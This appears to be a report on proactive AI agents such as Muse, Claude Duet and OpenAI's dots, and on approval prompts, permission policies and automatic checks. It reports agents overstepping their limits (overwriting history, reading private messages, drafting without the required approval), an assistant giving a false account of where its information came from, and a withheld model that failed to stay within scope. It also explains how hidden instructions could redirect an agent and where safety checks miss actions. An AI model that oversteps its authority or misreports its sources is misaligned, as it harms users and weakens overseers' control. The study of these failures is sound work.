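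A balance quoted to the cent doesn't prove that Muse read a real record, because a language model can produce a precise number as easily as a round one. According to Meta, some of the false messages contained invented Bitcoin balances. El Destape's *La grave falla interna en la nueva inteligencia artificial de Meta* reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team said such hallucinations tend to concern finance or security. That makes invention more plausible, though both statements come from Meta, which makes the product.

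The best evidence would be the exact text the model received before it wrote the message. If that text included the two balances, investigators could trace their source; otherwise, the model probably invented them. Meta could check this if it kept the text, but the employee could not.

Meta's account of the timing is also doubtful. In late September, a member of the same team said on social media that a similar problem was a temporary glitch that had been fixed the same day. The fishing message arrived more than a month later.

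### How Apple and Google responded

Apple had begun to change its rules before Reuters published. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* that on October 2 Apple promised to let users grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action". Shivam (2026) explains in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that the permission exists partly for backup software, which must copy everything on the disk. An app could never grant itself this access, because the user had to add it in the settings. Apple did not name Muse, but it announced the change days after the Aten dispute and cited the growing autonomy of AI agents.

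The details came on November 16, in a test version of macOS 27.3. Until then, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access had covered many powers. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* lists several: reading and sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling other apps. Apple has split this setting into two, one for assistive technology and another, System & App Protection Override, for software that automates tasks by controlling other apps. The second lets the user choose which apps the software can control, so a user could allow an agent into Mail but not Messages.

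Users can also make an app ask every time it needs access, and an icon in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another through the override. Users can still grant Full Disk Access, but they see a fuller warning and are encouraged to grant access to particular folders instead.

For people who already use Muse, the update does not seem to close the Mac route that Reuters found, although Reuters reported that it effectively did. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that the changes apply only to new requests and that existing permissions stay valid. Someone who gave Muse accessibility access in September would therefore keep that route open until they found and changed the setting. Apple was still testing the update, with a public release expected in December. The German report *macOS 27.3* adds that users can turn off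 the new warnings with special commands, which also limits the added controls.

Google told Reuters that it was considering ways to give people more control over what they authorise for AI agents, but gave no details. It noted that Android users already have to deliberately grant access to notifications. This appears to conflict with the Meta employee's statement that Muse had the permission by default. One possible explanation is that Muse asks for it during setup, and people accept it along with everything else.

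### What a consent screen leaves out

These cases suggest that a consent screen does not show what a permission makes possible. The Signal reminder is the best example. A person could carefully read and accept a prompt about notifications and still be surprised when an assistant brings up her sister's message. The prompt describes a type of access, but the user has to work out which apps it affects and what a model could do with their contents.

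Google's objection has some merit, though. Most people know that notifications show messages, so someone who thought about the prompt for a minute might foresee the problem. A clearer prompt could also help, for example one that says "This includes messages from Signal and WhatsApp". Aten's dispute adds little support for the lesson, because he says he never granted the access.

A better description can only help so much, however, because the consequences of a permission also depend on the software that has it. Shivam compares a backup program with an agent. Both may have Full Disk Access, but the backup program copies the files, while the agent can interpret what it reads and act on it. Apple can accurately state that an app will be able to read every message on the Mac, but it can't predict that the app will turn one of them into an article idea.

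Limits on which apps an agent can reach depend less on how carefully people read. If an agent can reach Mail but not Messages, a user who skims the warning still has some protection. In the Reuters tests, the iPhone protected Signal by blocking the request. But some people would like a reminder to answer their sister, and Muse couldn't find her message by that route on an iPhone even if they asked.

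### Asking the assistant how it knows

Aten first asked Muse where it had got its information, and Meta has acknowledged that the answer was wrong. A language model generates an answer to this question the same way it generates any other text. Unless the surrounding software records where each piece of text came from and shows the model that record, the model has to guess, and a wrong guess can sound as confident as a right one. Asking Muse again would only have produced another answer of the same kind. Muse's original explanation about notifications was plausible, and Reuters tests later found Muse doing something similar on Android.

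An audit needs a record made at the time by software other than the assistant. For Aten's suggestion, a useful entry would give the date, the source (say, the Messages connector), the number of messages read and the permission that allowed the access. An assistant could then explain the record in ordinary language, and the user could check the explanation against it.

volny.centrum.cz argues that questioning the agent was the only means Aten had of tracing the information. Yet Meta had advertised a complete audit trail. Whether such a trail could settle a dispute like this one depends on whether it covers what Muse reads as well as what it does. A list of emails sent and purchases made would not explain how Muse knew about the iPhone conversation. An entry that said only "took a screenshot" would not help much either, since it would not show which messages were on the screen.

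Meta, a party to the dispute, also runs the audit trail. Records kept by the operating system are more independent. Aten could cite Apple's list of apps with Full Disk Access against Meta, though that list shows only which apps have permission, not what they have read. The iPhone's App Privacy Report goes further by showing how apps use their permissions and which internet domains they contact.

Apple's new menu bar icon gives a similar independent signal on the Mac, but someone who is away from the computer while an agent works won't see it. Early testers complain that the icon stays on for apps they approved long ago, such as tools for arranging windows, and that they can't dismiss it. People may stop noticing an icon that is nearly always there, even when the app in control is an agent.

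## Claude Duet and OpenAI's dots: which actions need approval

Claude Duet and OpenAI's dots are proactive assistants that sort actions by risk. Some actions go ahead without the user's approval, others wait for it, and a few are never allowed. OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026, and Anthropic opened its preview of Duet three weeks later. Almost all the details of these rules come from the two companies, mostly through press reports. The details describe how the products are supposed to behave, and outside tests might not confirm them.

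### Duet's four groups of actions

Duet has its own virtual machine and browser, so it can keep working while the user's phone and computer are off. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026) lists some jobs Anthropic suggests for it, including drafting reminders for unpaid invoices, running payroll in Gusto and sending contracts for signature through Docusign. A payroll error could pay the wrong people, which is more serious than a bad draft that wastes a minute of the user's time. The table sorts such actions using the rules in Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* and other reports.

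| Group | Examples | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead without the user | Reading connected apps, preparing a briefing, drafting a message | The user can ignore or discard the result |
| Waits for approval | Sending a message, signing a document, deleting information | The action affects other people or is hard to undo |
| Needs new approval every time | Making a payment, creating an account | Approving one payment doesn't settle whether the next is acceptable |
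| Refused even with approval | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, entering someone else's account | Losses can be large, or the user has no right to approve |

The Indian Express reports that actions in the first group, which the other rules don't cover, go to a classifier for approval instead of the user, and that Anthropic also uses this classifier in its programming agent, Claude Code.

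Anthropic says Duet doesn't ask for approval of every action because people who see too many requests learn to tap through them. The company calls this approval fatigue "a serious issue" and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

It makes sense to require new approval for each payment, because a user who accepts a $140 repair has not accepted a $900 one. Creating an account can also have consequences, since it usually means accepting a company's terms and giving it personal details, and a free trial may start charging a month later.

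Under this rule, users can't choose "Allow Always" for spending, as Robb reportedly did in Muse, but his trouble came from messages. Only certain actions need approval each time, so users can presumably give longer-lasting approval for some of the others. If those include routine replies, a stranger could again receive an address under an old approval. Duet needs explicit consent to share private information, but Help Net Security's examples are health and financial details, and it is less clear how the rule treats a home address.

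The restrictions on the fourth group of actions protect users even when they are tired or an attacker has tricked them into tapping "approve". A bad trade can lose money before anyone notices, and a bank transfer to a stranger is often hard to recover. If an action uses someone else's account, the user is the wrong person to approve it.

Anthropic is less strict about letting Claude view financial accounts than about letting it move money. In November it began testing a feature that lets US subscribers link bank and investment accounts to Claude and ask about their balances and spending.

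### Hard cases at the boundaries

Suppose a client writes, "Could we see a first draft soon?" and Duet drafts the reply "Of course, you'll have it by Friday." The reply commits the user to a deadline, even though it is polite and contains nothing secret.

Reports differ on whether the user would see this email before it goes out. NDTV Profit reports that Duet waits for approval before it sends a message. Help Net Security says Duet asks about "potentially sensitive messages", which might not include a friendly note to a client. Under the second rule, Duet could send the email without showing it to the user, because a check for card numbers and health details would not catch a promise.

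Checking the action against the user's intent is more likely to catch the commitment. The reply would match if the user had said "tell her Friday is fine", but if they had said only "keep her happy", it would be unclear whether the request covered promising a date. An approval prompt would help, though the user could still miss "by Friday" in a pleasant paragraph. Highlighting dates, prices and promises in the prompt would make the commitment easier to notice.

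Calendar changes raise a similar problem. Scheduling meetings is one of the simpler jobs Anthropic suggests for Duet, but moving a meeting usually notifies everyone invited. If the software treated this as a calendar edit and not a message, colleagues could hear about the change before the user did.

Overwriting can also delete data. An assistant that replaces last quarter's figures in a spreadsheet has deleted the old ones, unless the program keeps earlier versions. A rule that covers only commands named "delete" would not apply here.

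Duet's rules on money don't exactly match the size of the risk. With approval, Duet can run payroll for twenty employees. But it won't move $50 from the owner's savings account to her checking account, even though she could move it back within a minute. One argument for the stricter rule is that an exception for the user's own accounts would require the software to identify them correctly every time. A complete ban avoids the risk of misidentifying an account, and it causes the owner little inconvenience because she can make the transfer herself.

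The ban on entering other people's accounts could be more awkward for the small businesses Duet is meant for. A bookkeeper may log in to a client's accounting software every week with the client's permission. Duet could help her with that work only if it treats the login as hers rather than the client's.

### One message from draft to sending

Suppose Dana runs a print shop and a customer has not paid a $600 invoice. Her request to chase the payment could go through these steps, although the two automatic checks may run in a different order.

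1. On a regular check of her accounts, Duet finds the overdue invoice and tells Dana. She replies, "Send them a reminder."
2. Duet drafts an email. To make payment easy, it includes the shop's bank account number.
3. A classifier that looks for sensitive information blocks the draft. Duet's instructions forbid it to share full bank account numbers, even when the user asks, so it removes the number and submits a new version.
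4. A separate automatic check compares the action with what Dana asked for. It runs outside the model that wrote the email.
5. An approval card shows Dana the proposed action, the recipients and the text. She taps to approve it.
6. Another service adds the credential for her email account, and the email goes out.

It matters that the card is outside the model because the model reads text from strangers. If Dana approved actions in the conversation itself, the model might mistake an email containing the words "Dana approves this" for her approval. Nothing Duet reads can press a button on the card. Unlike Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, the card also doesn't depend on the model remembering to wait.

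A hidden instruction could still change what the card shows. For example, an earlier email in the thread, apparently from the customer, might ask the shop to write to a new address that belongs to a fraudster. Duet might then address the reminder there. The action would still look like the one Dana requested, so it could pass the intent check, and Dana would have to notice the wrong address on the card.

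The strict rule in step 3 is inconvenient for Dana. Customers who pay by bank transfer need the account number, so she has to send it herself or direct them to another way of paying. The rule is more flexible for information about health and personal finances, where the user's instruction to send it can count as consent. Anthropic acknowledges that during the preview these checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

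### Passwords, tokens and cookies

Duet can sign in to a website without the model receiving the password. The user types it into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to the cloud browser. The browser then enters it on the site. Anthropic plans to support 1Password, a password manager, so that users can approve a sign-in without typing anything.

After a user signs in, a website usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps them signed in. Someone who copied the cookie might be able to get into the account without the password. Duet's model controls the browser by sending commands to open pages, click and type, but it can't read the cookies. For connected apps, a separate service outside the agent's workspace adds the sign-in token to each request.

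Payments follow the same principle. Link pays with a virtual card, as it can for Muse, so the user's real card number stays private.

These measures protect the credentials from theft, but they don't prevent misuse of the account. Once the browser has signed in to Dana's email, Duet can write messages there without knowing her password. It could also forward a private email if a hidden instruction made it do so. The checks and the approval card have to stop that kind of misuse.

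Criminals could also copy the password form. According to Anthropic, a genuine request appears only during a sign-in that the user started, and only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, so an email that claims to come from Duet and asks for a password is fraudulent. Users could forget this, because someone who has left Duet working may expect it to need a password while they are away.

### Connected apps and memory

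Apps that users have already connected to Claude carry over to Duet. Someone who linked her email in spring to find one old message may start Duet in autumn and have an assistant that checks her whole inbox every few hours. The technical permission is the same, but she may never have meant to authorise regular checks. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that dots share plugin permissions with ChatGPT and OpenAI's other agents, which raises the same issue.

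Disconnecting an app stops new access but does not erase what the assistant has already saved. Suppose Duet reads an email from Dana's accountant and saves a note that the shop is losing money. If Dana disconnects her email the next day, Duet can no longer open the message, but it still has the note because its memory is separate from the email connection.

Duet keeps using its history and memory until the user deletes the history or resets the memory. Deleting the account removes everything stored. Ordinary Claude also lets users edit or delete individual memory items, a feature Anthropic announced in August. Duet draws on the same account memory, so these edits and deletions may also change some of the information Duet uses.

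Dots gave users less control at launch. People could not view or edit individual memories, and resetting a dot deleted its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks together. If a dot wrongly recorded a holiday in Turkey, as in AI Engineer's example, its user could tell it about the mistake but could not check that the old entry was gone.

### Duet's weaknesses and what users can watch

Anthropic admits that Duet can misread a conversation or misjudge urgency. A Reuters report carried by KSL says Duet is also less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets.

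Duet checks the user's accounts only every few hours, which adds to the problem with urgency. If a customer writes at 10:15 and needs an answer by 11, Duet may not see the message in time, however well it judges urgency. More frequent checks would use up more of the user's subscription allowance, since background checks count towards it. The Indian Express quotes Google's description of Gemini Spark as "your 24/7 personal AI agent", but users can't tell from a label like that how often an assistant checks their accounts or what it can do with what it finds.

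At launch, users could not watch Duet's browser, but they could follow its progress in a task list and give it new instructions while it worked. The list might show that Duet is comparing suppliers, but not that it has opened the website of a different firm with a similar name. The user might not have a chance to notice the mistake until the approval card appears, and might miss it then because the name looks right.

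A dot is easier to watch. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that users can open its cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* adds that a dot's tasks appear as in progress, scheduled or completed. A live view is useful when someone suspects a problem, but people delegate work so they don't have to watch it. For anything done overnight, they need a record to read in the morning.

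Both products are mainly for work. Anthropic aims Duet at professionals and small-business owners, although Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* notes that Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans did not include it at launch. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* thought dots also seemed designed more for professionals than for ordinary consumers.

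Anthropic has tested Duet on routine tasks, on tasks with hidden instructions and on situations that encourage it to exceed its authority. Anthropic's staff tried to make Duet leak information or act without approval, and an outside security firm examined the service with access to its source code. Tests of the cloud browser and password form were still under way when Help Net Security described the safeguards. That report gives no failure rates for the safeguards.

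### What dots do unasked

A dot's unprompted research, which OpenAI calls proactive research, is read-only, except that the dot can save private notes. The tools for this research can't send messages to other people, change anything in an app or control a browser or computer. Users can write Custom Rules about what a dot may do by itself, but those rules can't loosen these limits.

One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. The read-only limit allowed the dot to find the problem without being asked, but left the decision to send the invoice to the tester.

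Claude Duet's background routines follow the same approval rules as the work a user requests, so Duet relies on those checks to stop any unwanted action. OpenAI's dots, by contrast, have no tools for taking such an action during proactive research.

The separation is incomplete because a hidden instruction in an email could get into the dot's notes and influence a later task. Read-only access also leaves open whether a dot should read something at all. Aten complained that Muse had read his messages, although it had only made a suggestion.

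Users can also schedule regular checks, such as a review of the calendar every morning. Proactive research is read-only, but scheduled tasks follow different rules and may be able to make changes.

### When dots ask, and how to stop them

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own. A dot starts with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes how Custom Rules can then set which actions a dot takes independently, which need approval and which it can't take. If an action could affect the user's accounts or share information, an automatic review checks it against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Users must always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

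Custom Rules leave more of the decisions about which actions need approval to the user. A freelancer who sends the same monthly report to the same client could let her dot send it without asking. But if she wrote the rule too broadly, for example by allowing all emails to that client, the dot's next reply could include a price she had not agreed to.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests a stricter approach to email. Under its rules, the dot must get approval for the exact wording and recipients, and must ask before making any commitment for the user, including the Friday deadline. The article also warns that a budget is a limit and does not authorise a purchase, so a user who sets aside $100 for a coffee maker may not want one to arrive the next day.

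These rules are still only instructions to the model, like Yue's. According to the article, a privacy instruction doesn't restrict a dot's access. A user who wants to keep medical emails private is safer not connecting the mailbox that contains them.

Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. A dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a shop's website. The biometric check is part of the wallet, so it may not apply to those purchases, which would make the approval prompt more important.

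A user can pause a dot from its profile, but this may not stop scheduled tasks or work the dot has passed to another OpenAI agent. The user may need to stop each of those separately. Someone who pauses a dot after noticing a mistake could therefore think everything has stopped while a delegated job continues. Yue's attempt to stop OpenClaw from her phone shows why this matters.

OpenAI's system can also pause or stop a dot, but only if it detects malicious instructions or behaviour. This could help when nobody is watching.

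### The model's own sense of its limits

OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra. The day before they launched, one of the company's safety executives discussed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that OpenAI was holding back. The executive said it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", CBS News reports. Chief executive Sam Altman played down the decision, saying the model had done a little worse on a few tests.

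OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces, under the default rules for asking users for approval. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI classed 3 percent of the outcomes as misaligned, compared with 8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the tests difficult on purpose and ran them on the model rather than on a dot, so the figures don't predict how often a dot will go wrong in ordinary use.

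Misaligned outcomes occurred even with approval rules. A model can cause trouble without breaking those rules if it treats an old approval as a new one, or treats an action as too minor to need approval. This is more likely when an assistant handles several jobs at once. For example, a user might let a dot share a draft contract with one client, and the dot might then take that as permission to share it with another.

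The withheld model also shows that a newer version can be worse at staying within its limits. A user who has learned when her assistant asks for approval may need to check again after the company replaces the model, even if her settings haven't changed.

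## Whether people catch mistakes when asked to approve

An approval prompt protects users only if they notice problems with the proposed action. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command. The study involved programmers' tools, but a smaller independent experiment from the same month used everyday tasks such as travel and email.

### The test with 1,053 people

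Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the larger study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

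Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6 percent). Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
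| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers alone stopped 143 commands, the check alone stopped 937 (89.0 percent), and the two together stopped 943 (89.6 percent). As Willison points out, the check still lets 11 percent through, and the testers would have stopped few of those.

The person adds so little partly because testers tended to miss the same commands as the check. Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it allowed, or 5 percent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Some commands may have looked harmless to both.

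The figure of 943 combines two separate results, because nobody tested people and the check together. People who see only a few prompts might read them more carefully. But even if testers had refused 17 percent of the 116 commands, roughly their rate early in a session, the total would have reached only about 957.

### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design as it stood in March 2026:

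1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
2. Most other actions go to a language model that gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it says block, the model considers the action again and reasons at greater length.
4. If it still says block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops Claude and turns to the user.

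The checking model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations. This addresses the weakness in Steinberger's "Guardian" agents, which a working agent can sometimes persuade. The checking model also doesn't receive the files and web pages that Claude has read, so a misleading page can't influence it directly. But without them, it can't trace where Claude found a detail. If Claude proposes to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the checking model can't determine whether Claude looked it up or made it up.

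The second look greatly reduced false alarms in Anthropic's tests. The quick filter blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4 percent. But the full process also missed more dangerous actions. Of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude went further than an employee wanted, the quick filter missed 6.6 percent and the full process missed 17 percent, or about nine cases.

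In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude might overwrite part of the project's history. A household assistant could make the same mistake if its owner said "sort out the invoices" and it paid them all.

Those 52 cases are probably a better guide to a personal assistant's mistakes than the testers' commands. A clearly dangerous command inserted into an ordinary coding session has little to do with the user's request, so a check that compares the two should flag it. But when an assistant goes too far while trying to help, its action usually resembles the request.

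### How much approval fatigue explains

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue could explain the fall, but the later group may also have included more careless people, since testers who clicked fastest may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

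Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but wouldn't address either of these problems.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93 percent that Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 commands in 100 are fine, someone who reads every prompt will also approve 97.

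The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without an automatic check, those users would realistically have had no check on what the assistant did.

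### Approving a plan or each step

Claude Code users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. One likely reason is that a plan describes things the user can judge. Suppose an assistant is booking a train. Its plan might say, "Take the 9:15 to Leeds on Friday, pay up to £60, and tell Sam you'll arrive at noon." Someone travelling on Saturday would probably notice the mistake. If the assistant instead asks separately for permission to open the website, choose a date, enter a name and press "Continue", each request looks reasonable and only one shows the wrong day.

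This suggests that assistants should ask fewer, larger questions. But the 39 percent doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes, because users may reject a sound plan if they prefer another approach or have changed their minds. To compare the two kinds of prompt properly, researchers would have to put the same mistake into a plan and into a single step.

A large question also has weaknesses. If Ruth approves the heating firm, the price limit, the new meeting time and the door code together, she could miss a wrong meeting time among three correct details. The assistant would still have to ask her again if the plan changed, for example because of the extra £20 part.

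*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation during a task with confirmation only at the end. People supervised a simulated agent that managed a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Its mistakes included failing to replace an out-of-stock item in the shopping task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the 48 participants preferred to confirm along the way, and note that one early error can otherwise force a restart. It might therefore work better to ask people to approve the plan, and then to check with them at the one or two points where a mistake would spoil everything after it, than to prompt them at every click or only at the end.

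Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of the manual setting in its browser assistant. In the older version, Claude lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take, and the user approves or changes the plan. In the newer one, Claude may ask a question or two about the task, then requests approval for each action. Manual is the more cautious setting, but its newer version uses the kind of prompt that Claude Code users almost always accept.

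### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting records from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode.

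These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, although serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic does not report how many sessions were flagged in each mode or how many there were in total.

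The users also chose their own mode. People who approved commands by hand may have been working on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives each one more chances to go wrong. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show that the check caused the difference.

### What the coding study leaves open

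Anthropic designed the tester study, sells the product that did well in it and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The results are still hard to dismiss because the gap is so large. Even if the testers had refused three times as many commands, the check would have blocked more than twice that number.

However, the testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a test environment had been destroyed. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more attentive, or more eager to finish. The study also reports only how often each side stopped dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode rarely blocks safe commands, but it comes from a different test.

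Personal messages are also very different from shell commands. Suppose a user tells an assistant to answer her sister, and it writes, "Saturday works for me," but the user is free only on Sunday. An automatic check would find nothing dangerous in the reply and nothing in the request to contradict it. The user would know it was wrong as soon as she read it. With messages like this, a person who reads the prompt might add many more than 6 catches in 1,053.

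### A test with everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated personal assistant through one day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach.

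One group approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group approved or refused only ten, which a language model had selected in advance and which included all seven cases of overreach. For this group, the other eight actions went ahead without approval. A third group wrote rules before the day began. The table shows how often the first two groups approved each case of overreach.

| Action nobody had asked for | Asked about every action | Asked when the model flagged it |
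|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** |

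In the second group, the model flagged every case of overreach, and people then approved nearly half of them. A check that only asks the user to decide stops overreach only when the user says no. If the model had blocked all ten actions instead, it would have stopped the overreach but also three actions that the user needed.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight even if they had not requested it. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates to 32 percent and 40 percent. But about 40 percent of the participants in these two groups let the assistant read private messages that it did not need for the task.

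Yan's participants still refused a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts they saw described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and the session took only about 11 minutes. The actions were also very different from shell commands, so the comparison can't show how much the wording helped. It does suggest that people review actions better when they understand what the assistant is about to do.

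The group that received 10 prompts approved slightly more overreach than the group that received 18, so fewer prompts did not make people stricter in this study. However, 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. As in the coding study, participants had nothing real to lose, because the bank account and messages were fictional.

### Confidence without detection

People who miss a mistake often don't suspect that they have. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

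Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Because most participants who missed the error felt sure of their work, an assistant can't rely on users to say when they need help with a review.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Right after a task in which the tests had failed, participants fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These groups are very small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the pattern is plausible for a personal assistant. Its owner might check every message for a day after it sends a bad one, then go back to approving at a glance.

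### Automatic checks spread beyond coding

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change extended automatic checks from code to email, documents and websites. Anthropic notes that its published data apply only to Claude Code, so they don't show how well the checks work in the other apps.

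Its browser guide is more cautious than the default setting. For money, messages sent in the user's name and important files, it advises users to stay close and review the work, or to consider switching back to manual approval. Those tasks make up much of what people want a personal assistant for. In every mode, Claude in Chrome must ask before it enters sensitive information on a website, and it can't make purchases or permanently delete email. Like Duet's groups of actions, these limits don't depend on anyone's attention. The guide neither forbids messages like the reply to the sister nor always requires approval for them.

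### From a written rule to a blocked action

Users can also make some decisions in advance by writing a permission policy, a set of rules about what the assistant may do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for such policies and tried five commercial agents. They divide the process into three stages: the user specifies a rule, the system derives an internal version of it, and that version is enforced when the assistant acts. The table follows an invented rule, "Don't give my home address to people I don't know", through these stages.

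| Stage | Ways to do it | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | A sentence, a menu such as "allow, ask, never", a structured rule, or a program | The menu offers choices about messages in general but none about addresses |
| Derive | Use the rule exactly as given, translate it by a fixed method, let a model interpret it, or let a model predict what the user wants | A model decides that a buyer who has written twice is somebody the user knows |
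| Enforce | Ordinary code, a model's judgement, a question to the user, or nothing beyond the agent's cooperation | Code that searches for "12 Mill Lane" misses "the blue house opposite the station" |

Yue's instruction to OpenClaw fits the last option in the table, because nothing enforced it except the agent.

Researchers have concentrated on three goals. Twelve of the 21 systems reduce the work of writing rules, for example by accepting ordinary sentences or predicting the user's wishes. Eleven express rules in a precise, formal way. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, so the decision doesn't depend on a language model's judgement at the time. No system achieves all three. The goals conflict in the address rule, for example, which is simple to say but hard to turn into exact code.

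The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 tended instead either to ask the user often or to let a model decide in ways the user could barely see or control. The agents were Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval for every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote browser, the researchers found no permissions to set, and it opened Gmail freely.

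With the "Needs approval" setting on, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. The action was marked in the browser's log as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, and Duet allows drafts without approval by design, but these users had chosen a setting under which Claude was supposed to ask first.

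Most of the products let users edit permissions later, while only six of the 21 proposed research systems clearly did. Claude Cowork was an exception among the products, because the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder once granted. These products change quickly, so some of the details may be out of date.

### When users write the rules

The 35 people in Yan's third group each set a simple policy with four rules, which covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

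The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they were prompted for most decisions during the day. They approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about. This rate may be high because people who strongly objected to an action could have chosen "never" and would not have been prompted. But even counting the actions that the rules blocked, 60 percent of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action and 46 percent in the group with the model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 60 and 40 percent remained statistically reliable.

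Yan could not establish why this group approved more. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. The group reported a strong sense of control, as did the other two. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but writing them took up much of the time saved.
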